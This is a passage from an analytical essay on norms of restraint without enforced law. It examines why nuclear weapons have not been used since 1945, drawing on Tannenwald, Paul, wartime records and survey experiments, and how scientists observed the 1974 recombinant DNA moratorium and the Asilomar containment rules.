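The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing well over 100,000 people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, although nine now have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Armies used gas mostly against people who could not reply in kind, but since 1945 states with nuclear weapons have not used them even against enemies that had none, and have sometimes lost wars to those enemies.

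### Owning the bomb and using it

Law has much more to do with who owns nuclear weapons than with whether the owners use them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire the bomb as simply the latest military technology, and that few governments think that way today. Stigma may have helped change their minds, but so may the treaty, the inspections, the cost and, for Australia, American protection. Non-possession is therefore poor evidence of what a norm can do without law.

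The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is a better example of restraint without formal law. The nuclear states have accepted no treaty that generally bans the use of these weapons. They have made narrower promises, for example in a protocol to the treaty that keeps Latin America free of nuclear weapons, and China says it will never use them first. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding advisory opinion that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. On the scale from no rule to enforced law, nuclear use is close to soft rules.

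### Four explanations

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, by either the enemy or its ally. This explains well how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved towards each other from the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American cities, but not why nuclear states showed restraint towards countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to retaliate on their behalf.

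A second explanation is military. A nuclear explosion may endanger the attacker's own troops, contaminate ground the attacker wants to occupy, or achieve little that ordinary bombs could not. On this view, nuclear weapons have gone unused for much the same reason Devereaux gives for gas.

Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo, an argument she made in her 1999 article and extended in a 2007 book. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul proposed a weaker restraint, which he calls a tradition. He thinks that leaders hold back largely because they fear for their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent, and that each crisis that passed without nuclear use made the next leader more reluctant to break the pattern. Paul calls this a tradition because nuclear states still plan for first use and threaten it,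 which they would not be expected to do if nuclear use were unthinkable.

Deterrence explains little of the restraint in wars against opponents who could not retaliate, so researchers have to use records of what officials said to distinguish between the other three explanations. If the weapons were unsuitable, officials should have talked about targets and costs. If Paul is right, they should also have considered the damage to their country's reputation. If there was a taboo, some should have ruled out nuclear use without weighing costs and benefits. Tannenwald counts both concern for reputation and outright refusal as evidence of a taboo, so she and Paul partly disagree about what to call the same evidence.

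### Korea

In late November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force, and the American-led army faced defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for not using the atomic bomb. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere.

The political reasons were at least as prominent. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would therefore damage the United States' standing in the world even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing. When President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

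Truman was also personally averse to using nuclear weapons. After the largest conventional American bomb barely scarred a dam on the Yalu River, the head of the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. Truman refused to use one. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, but in the same passage he said that he could not order a third world war. His moral feeling is therefore hard to separate from his fear of escalation.

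Tannenwald also noticed that officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. Few thought that good targets existed but opposed using the bomb on them. She infers that attitudes to the weapon shaped judgements about its usefulness. Those judgements could instead have shaped the attitudes, since an officer who saw no targets had a good reason to oppose using the bomb.

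Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end the Korean War quickly, and his National Security Council discussed nuclear weapons seven times that spring. The US stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer an obstacle. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear weapons and others, and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" on using them would have to be destroyed. But in March Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb in the present state of world opinion. Both men were speaking privately to advisers, and both plainly resented the constraint.

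In May the Council nevertheless approved a plan to attack China with nuclear weapons if the truce talks broke down. As one general outlined it, American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then kill them in the open with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gave other things time to happen. Even so, a government that approves such a plan does not find it unthinkable, so Paul's idea of a tradition describes Eisenhower better than a taboo does.

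### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War to a much weaker enemy that had no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the American decision not to use nuclear weapons. He believed small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused.

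Others doubted that the weapons would have helped. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a secret 1967 study for the Pentagon, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage. They also warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. Officials worried too that using nuclear weapons would bring China into the war, although the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than civilian officials did.

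Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Pentagon, came close to testing the military explanation. In 1965 he described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One used a nuclear explosion over the battlefield but produced only conventional effects on the target, and another used a nuclear explosion in the United States. The planners opposed every version, and Cohen concluded that setting off a nuclear explosive in war was itself the political taboo. He wrote this account years later, as a frustrated advocate, and the planners may have feared the precedent more than the act. But they cannot have been objecting to blast or fallout in Vietnam, because some of the designs would have caused none there.

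Other officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations were reluctant even to examine the option of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was famous for his reliance on cost-benefit analysis, but he said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case for considering nuclear weapons there. A 1967 White House memorandum listed using them among seven ways to speed up the war, but called it "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the American garrison at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington closed it down because they feared a leak, but rumours caused an outcry anyway.

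Richard Nixon seems to have had no such scruples. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly, as he bombed Cambodia. But no one can hide a nuclear explosion over a battlefield. The chance of exposure, q in the earlier inequality, is therefore close to 1, which makes this norm easier to uphold than the one against gas, where violators can deny everything and investigators may need years. The protests are weaker evidence of a nuclear norm, because the marchers opposed the whole war and did not know about the nuclear part of the plan.

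### The Gulf War of 1991

Deterrence is weakest as an explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its former patron, the Soviet Union, was not going to fight for it. Conditions also favoured small nuclear weapons, since Iraqi troops were massed in the desert, away from cities. American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons.

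President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with gas. When the defence secretary asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options, Powell replied that "we're not going to let that genie loose". John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said of tactical nuclear weapons that "we just don't do things like that". These officials used the language of a taboo and did not complain, as Eisenhower and Dulles had, about a constraint that other people imposed.

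The United States was hardly tempted to use nuclear weapons, however, because it expected to win with conventional forces. Powell also writes in his memoirs that a staff study found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division in the desert, which confirmed for him that they were impractical. Tannenwald answers that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because it had come to regard nuclear weapons as unusable. She and Price make a similar argument about armies' lack of preparation for gas. Both arguments are hard to test. For example, an army would want accurate conventional bombs even if nobody disapproved of nuclear ones.

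The norm against using nuclear weapons, however strong, did not extend to threats. During the 1991 Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker kept Iraq guessing about nuclear retaliation, a policy he called "calculated ambiguity", although the president had already ruled it out. The norm may also have made other kinds of destruction look acceptable by comparison. Conventional bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from the resulting disease and shortages.

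### What survey experiments show

Polls about Hiroshima suggest that the public came to share the officials' aversion to using nuclear weapons. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 85 percent of Americans supported Truman's decision to drop the bomb just after the war, but only 45 percent did by 2015. Respondents to these polls did not have to give up an advantage to avoid using the bomb, and several political scientists have designed experiments that present people with that tradeoff.

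In the experiment in *Atomic Aversion*, a national sample of Americans read a mock news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory. The president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the estimated chance of success for each type varied among respondents. When both had a 90 percent chance, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When conventional missiles had a 45 percent chance, about half did. Most of those who opposed nuclear use seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's account than to Tannenwald's.

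In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a scenario in which Iran had started a war by attacking an American warship. The president could march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The bombing was nuclear in two versions, killing 100,000 civilians in one and 2 million in the other, and conventional in a third, killing 100,000. Sixty percent approved of the nuclear attack whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million, according to a summary of the study by CISAC, Stanford's centre for security studies.

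Respondents also said which option they preferred. With 100,000 deaths in each case, 67 percent preferred the conventional attack to the invasion, and about 56 percent preferred the nuclear attack to the invasion. The nuclear stigma therefore lowered support by some 11 percentage points. Raising the death toll to 2 million lowered support by about another 8 points. The stigma had a real effect, but a norm that changes the preference of one person in nine is far from a taboo. The larger death toll also seemed to lead some respondents to justify the attack as retribution or to regard the civilians as complicit.

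Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found in experiments that the British, French and Israeli publics did not treat nuclear use as unthinkable either. Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge foreign governments more harshly than their own for using nuclear weapons. American planners had assumed so as early as 1950, when the policy paper NSC-68 predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war and that more people in Western Europe would doubt its justice. Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India varied only which country used the weapon. He reports in Lawfare that support was no lower when an allied or partner country struck than when the respondents' own did, and that between 37 and 54 percent approved of foreign use. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation.

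Sagan and Valentino, quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, conclude that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use during a war. If they are right, Dulles and Nixon may have feared a reaction that would not have come, at least from Americans. But leaders act on the outrage they expect, so if they overestimate it, the norm will still restrain them until one of them discovers the mistake.

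One objection to the experiments is that survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out the political stakes, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. More importantly, leaders' restraint need not come from public opinion. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with his view of Vietnam and that using nuclear weapons there was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) offers some independent support. He read the records of 26 Cold War wargames and found that experienced American officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none.

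Elite restraint of this kind depends on who holds office. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found no general human approach to nuclear use in a series of experiments that began in 2019 and used variations on the Iran scenario. Answers depended on context and on the individual, and the researchers examined political identity, the wish to punish, and gender as possible reasons. The study warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, so individual differences that average out in a survey could be decisive.

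### Threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and within days he put his nuclear forces on special alert. In September he said he was not bluffing. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence that autumn put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 50 percent if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops around Kherson. The troops withdrew in November, and Russia used no nuclear weapon.

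Ukraine has no nuclear weapons either, but deterrence may still help explain why Russia has not used its own there. The United States had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and it could have carried out that threat with conventional forces. Nuclear strikes on scattered Ukrainian units might also have achieved little. Russia may have worried about its reputation with China and India too, because it needed their trade and they had spoken against nuclear use. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared in November 2022 that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible".

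In his threats, Putin presented nuclear use as a last defence of the Russian state, which is the exception that the International Court of Justice left open. He never said, as Eisenhower did, that the bomb is simply another weapon, so the threats did not openly attack the norm. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, he disputed how the norm applies, which is the milder kind of dispute. But Russia widened the exception in November 2024, when it revised its nuclear doctrine to cover conventional attacks that critically threaten its sovereignty or territory, and to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack.

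The American war with Iran that began in February 2026 is closer to Tannenwald's cases. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and by the summer the United States had gone to war with it twice in about a year. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) observes that the American arsenal did not make Tehran capitulate. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq had also fought nuclear powers and were not cowed by their arsenals. Tannenwald suggests that such states may be bolder because they know how widely the world condemns nuclear use.

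The psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (May 2026) that President Trump might break the pattern because he had many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use. They called on Congress and senior officials to prevent such use, which would make those officials responsible for restraint if the president's own aversion to using nuclear weapons failed.

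Trump ruled out a nuclear strike on Iran around the end of August, on about the 186th day of the war (Nicastro 2026, *Iran War Day 186*). According to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*, he said that using a nuclear weapon made no sense because Iran was already "totally defeated militarily", and he called the question stupid. This reasoning leaves open what he would say about a war he was losing, although his impatience with the question might also show that he took the answer for granted. The idea was still under discussion in November, when the defence journalist Howard Altman (2026), in *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?*, called it absurd and argued that a strike would be a far greater disaster for the administration than the closing of the Strait of Hormuz.

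Technology may put more pressure on the norm than any single leader does. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that leaders' willingness to use precision nuclear weapons, which combine a small explosion with accurate guidance, would depend on their reasons for restraint. A leader who regards every nuclear weapon as taboo would refuse the precise ones too, but one who holds back because the bomb kills too many civilians or costs too much might decide that these objections no longer apply. Cohen's audience in 1965 rejected even weapons without nuclear effects on the target, but those officials had lived through the Cuban missile crisis three years earlier.

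### The prohibition treaty

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the stigma into law. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted by the United Nations in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use them. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN report republished by allAfrica.

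The parties to the nuclear ban treaty make up about 39 percent of UN members, more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to spread rapidly. But the critical states are the nine with nuclear weapons, and none has joined. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, also stayed away from the conference (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). The treaty shows how many governments reject nuclear weapons, but it does not legally bind any state that has them.

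Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty also want much more than non-use. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to set up a way of helping victims of nuclear use and testing but did not agree on how to fund it in the long term. The nuclear states can accept that they should not use the weapons first in a conventional war, but accepting that deterrence is illegitimate would mean giving up their reason for owning them. Tying non-use to disarmament could strengthen the stigma or lead the nuclear states to treat the whole subject as their critics' cause.

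The older agreements on possession are in worse condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor, which left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The latest conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, as the previous two had. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the New York conference that the number will probably grow. Non-use has outlasted these limits so far, so it does not seem to depend on them in the short term, but larger arsenals and more nuclear-armed states would create more opportunities for it to fail.

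### The five tests

Nuclear weapons provide better examples than gas does of leaders who could have used a weapon and were tempted to. Eisenhower in 1953 and Nixon in 1969 both had nuclear weapons, and both wanted a decisive blow to end a war that was causing heavy losses. The Gulf War of 1991 is a weaker case because the coalition could win without nuclear weapons.

Factors other than a norm could explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in each case, but they differ from case to case: a small stockpile in Korea in 1950, China's acceptance of a truce there in 1953, the danger of a wider war with China in Vietnam, and the strength of conventional forces in the Gulf in 1991. Concern about moral standing and world opinion appears in the records of every case. This favours some kind of norm, though Tannenwald was looking for such remarks and there are few cases.

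The records are the best part of the evidence, and far better than those for gas in 1939–45. They include men who hated the constraint as well as men who believed in it. Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon fit Paul's account of a tradition, in which leaders consider using the bomb and decide the political damage would be too great. The views of McNamara, Powell and Cohen's audience are closer to a taboo. However, nearly all of them were American, and Tannenwald grants that norms may be especially likely to restrain an open democracy. There is much less evidence about why the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, or how Israeli and Pakistani leaders think about theirs.

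No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no one knows how other states would react if one did. Governments have condemned nuclear threats. An actual attack might isolate the attacker and strengthen the norm, as some hoped would happen after the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria, or it might lead other states to use nuclear weapons too.

The record of non-use alone proves little about what would have happened without the norm. Britain in the Falklands, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and the United States in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Iran fought six wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. On the illustrative figures used earlier, non-use in all six would not quite triple the odds that a norm exists. Tannenwald concludes from the documents that without the stigma, some state would probably have used a nuclear weapon during the Cold War. The most likely case is Korea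 in the spring of 1953, because the US president wanted to use the bomb, had enough of them, and named the "tabu" as an obstacle, but even there the truce might have come first.

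## Recombinant DNA and the moratorium of 1974–75

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt, and before anyone knew whether the danger was real. The norms against gas and nuclear weapons, by contrast, took shape after armies had used both. No law required scientists to agree and nobody could punish those who refused, but the halt held for about seven months, until the biologists themselves ended it.

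### Joining DNA from different organisms

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to join DNA from unrelated species. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use it to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene each time it divides, a process called cloning. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, cloned frog DNA in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Their experiment raised hopes of using bacteria to make insulin and other drugs, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

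The choice of bacterium also raised fears. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour-causing virus, might spread if *E. coli* carrying it escaped from the laboratory.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor called Berg to protest, and Berg dropped the experiment after consulting colleagues. His decision did not bind other researchers, and Yi finds that it unintentionally left an opening for Cohen and Boyer, who went on to develop cloning with non-viral DNA.

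### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal meeting for specialists. Two worried participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee's letter, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. Other work with animal DNA could continue, but scientists should not undertake it "lightly". The halt would last until the hazards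 had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

Eleven scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," the 1974 letter that called for the moratorium. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

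### How fully scientists observed the halt

The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt "universally observed", as did Berg in a 2008 article quoted in Vermeer (2024), *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that no violation is known, which Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. Some support also comes from industry. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled in a 1983 article on human insulin that his own organisation stopped work until after the international meeting.

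Molecular biologists had not always honored such agreements. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that some who signed did not keep to it. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH during the later controversy and had little reason to exaggerate such lapses.

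The 1974 halt had several advantages over Lewis's agreement. Few laboratories had the skills and enzymes for gene splicing, and the people who ran them knew one another. Many depended on NIH grants, which other scientists in the field helped to award. Violators would also have had to publish their work to get credit for it, which would have revealed the violation. The chance of exposure, q in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to 1, whereas a scientist who handled a virus carelessly could expect nobody to notice.

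The moratorium's short duration also helped. With a meeting due within months, a laboratory that cheated would have gained only a brief lead over its rivals, and laboratories could do other gene-splicing work in the meantime. The limits were fairly clear, though they depended on exact wording. When *Nature* accidentally dropped a word from the letter, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought the letter banned his long-standing research, and he complained in print that the statement was pompous.

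### From a halt to levels of containment

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

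Nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science*, a later study of the moratorium and of gene editing, identifies containment as the solution, since it let scientists study a risk while keeping it inside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

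*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only ordinary precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals required safety cabinets and a ban on pipetting by mouth. DNA from mammals and birds required gloves, air pressure that kept germs in, and weakened bacteria. The highest level added airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

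On the last morning Berg asked for a show of hands on the provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson and Cohen. Within about a day, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that they required NIH-funded institutions to set up committees to oversee the work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization left each country to choose between the American guidelines and a British set. The voluntary halt had become a soft rule that the NIH could enforce by withdrawing funding.

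### The San Francisco breach

The first known violation of the NIH guidelines came in early 1977, when several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had arrived at UCSF from Germany six months earlier, cloned the rat gene in a new plasmid, pBR322. The NIH committee had approved the plasmid in January, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, as the guidelines also required. Ullrich apparently did not know that certification was a separate step.

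The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. Later accounts by Cook-Deegan and Yi contradict this. Both say the laboratory knew by 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, and Ullrich did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then cloned the gene again in another plasmid, which the NIH had certified on 18 April. In May his superiors announced the success at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

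The need to publish had made the 1974 halt easy to monitor, but it was less useful for detecting this breach, because the forbidden step was in the method and the laboratory could repeat the experiment with an approved plasmid and publish that. Rivals became suspicious because the group had finished so quickly while a Harvard team was taking much longer, but the public learned of the breach only in late September, from a reporter at *Science*. The Senate held hearings, but UCSF and the NIH took no further action. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the approved ones, and the director had already certified it that July.

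Cook-Deegan suggests that the delay may have mattered politically, because Congress was considering stricter, permanent rules that spring and news of the breach might have led it to pass them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that among the young scientists there it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

### Companies and a city council

The guidelines did not cover research that companies paid for themselves, though Cook-Deegan says that private laboratories followed them voluntarily. The laboratories had reason to comply, since a scandal could have brought legislation. The guidelines required the highest level of containment for cloning the natural human insulin gene, so Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, paid chemists to build an artificial version that was not restricted in the same way. This did not violate the guidelines, and it avoided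 the hazard that most worried the rule-makers, unknown stretches of human or viral DNA.

Some residents and scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not want to leave the matter to the NIH. In July 1976 the city council imposed its own moratorium on the experiments that needed stricter containment. After a panel of residents studied the question for several months, the council lifted the moratorium in early 1977 and made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, binding on everyone in the city. This turned a scientists' norm into law, which companies that later opened there had to obey. Other local governments also passed ordinances.

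### The Soviet weapons programme

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. At the end, their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation it had created in 1973–74 to bring modern genetics into a secret biological weapons programme.

Formal law did no better than the scientists' norm at restraining the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing these weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was a party but went on expanding its programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Former scientists at Biopreparat, which was part of the programme, have described deliberately engineering disease-causing bacteria to resist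 antibiotics. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer such work because it might produce a dangerous germ by accident.

None of the conditions that had helped in 1974 applied to these laboratories. Their scientists gained nothing by publishing, their funder wanted the forbidden results, and colleagues abroad could not disapprove of work they did not know about. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states made the Convention. Scientists' disapproval could affect a colleague's career but had little influence on a government.

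### Who set the agenda

David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the conference by setting aside military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Mertz later recalled that she had also thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

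Critics also argue that the scientists wanted to keep control of their field. Fredrickson's account partly supports this. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described lawsuits and the agencies that might take charge, and he writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". Some also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity about it would distract from safety. From 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, and none became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

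Defenders of Asilomar reply that a narrower agenda made agreement possible. The participants barely managed to settle the containment levels in three and a half days, and they had no special authority on eugenics or war. Sixteen journalists attended, so the debate was hardly secret, and the NIH later added non-scientists to its committee. Cook-Deegan adds that inflexible legislation would have been a serious mistake, given how useful the research became and how slight the hazards proved. Fredrickson, though, thinks it unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned afterwards, which would also weaken Cook-Deegan's argument, since it relies on hindsight.

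The critics have the stronger argument about who was represented. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 seem to have agreed, since they invited ethicists and social scientists and put biological weapons on the programme. But the scientists' restraint was still real, even though they wanted to avoid legislation. That motive shows that they expected outside control, as well as their colleagues' disapproval, if they did not hold back.

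### Erosion or learning

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then infectious disease specialists had reviewed the evidence at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Other researchers had shown that bacteria exchange genes across species in nature, and tests had confirmed that the new plasmids were safe. Johnson attributes the relaxation to this expertise and to practical experience.

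Other pressures also favored loosening the rules. The cloning of the first hormone genes shifted attention from risks to benefits, and the scientists who found the rules burdensome were often the ones advising on them. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that the experts' wishes were influencing their findings.

Most of the evidence still suggests that the rules were relaxed because scientists had learned more about the risks. The Asilomar statement had said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved, so relaxing the rules was part of the original agreement. There is also little sign that the norm eroded. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, called the dangers "imaginary", but investigators found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines anyway. Most scientists disagreed about how much containment each experiment needed but accepted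 that they should contain a real hazard.

### The five tests

Several laboratories could have done the deferred experiments and were tempted to. The 1974 letter mentioned groups that were planning to splice viral DNA, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told hundreds of colleagues that he was stopping type 1 experiments already under way. The temptation was modest, however, because everyone expected the halt to be short and the race for insulin, with its commercial rewards, had not yet begun.

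Self-protection might explain part of the restraint, which neither law nor the technology being useless can explain. Laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill from an accident. When Berg tested his own staff after an earlier safety meeting, all of them had antibodies to SV40. Scientists also feared losing public money and their freedom to regulate themselves.

The norm's role is unusually easy to examine because the organisers taped the conference. Curtiss's pledge and Singer's challenge to Watson show scientists treating the halt as an obligation and putting the burden of proof on whoever wanted to end it.

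There was no breach during the moratorium to show how scientists would have reacted to one. Later, under the guidelines, the UCSF laboratory went unpunished for a breach that began as a mistake. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, was treated more severely after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 and misled his collaborators about it. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, though mainly for violating the rules that protect patients.

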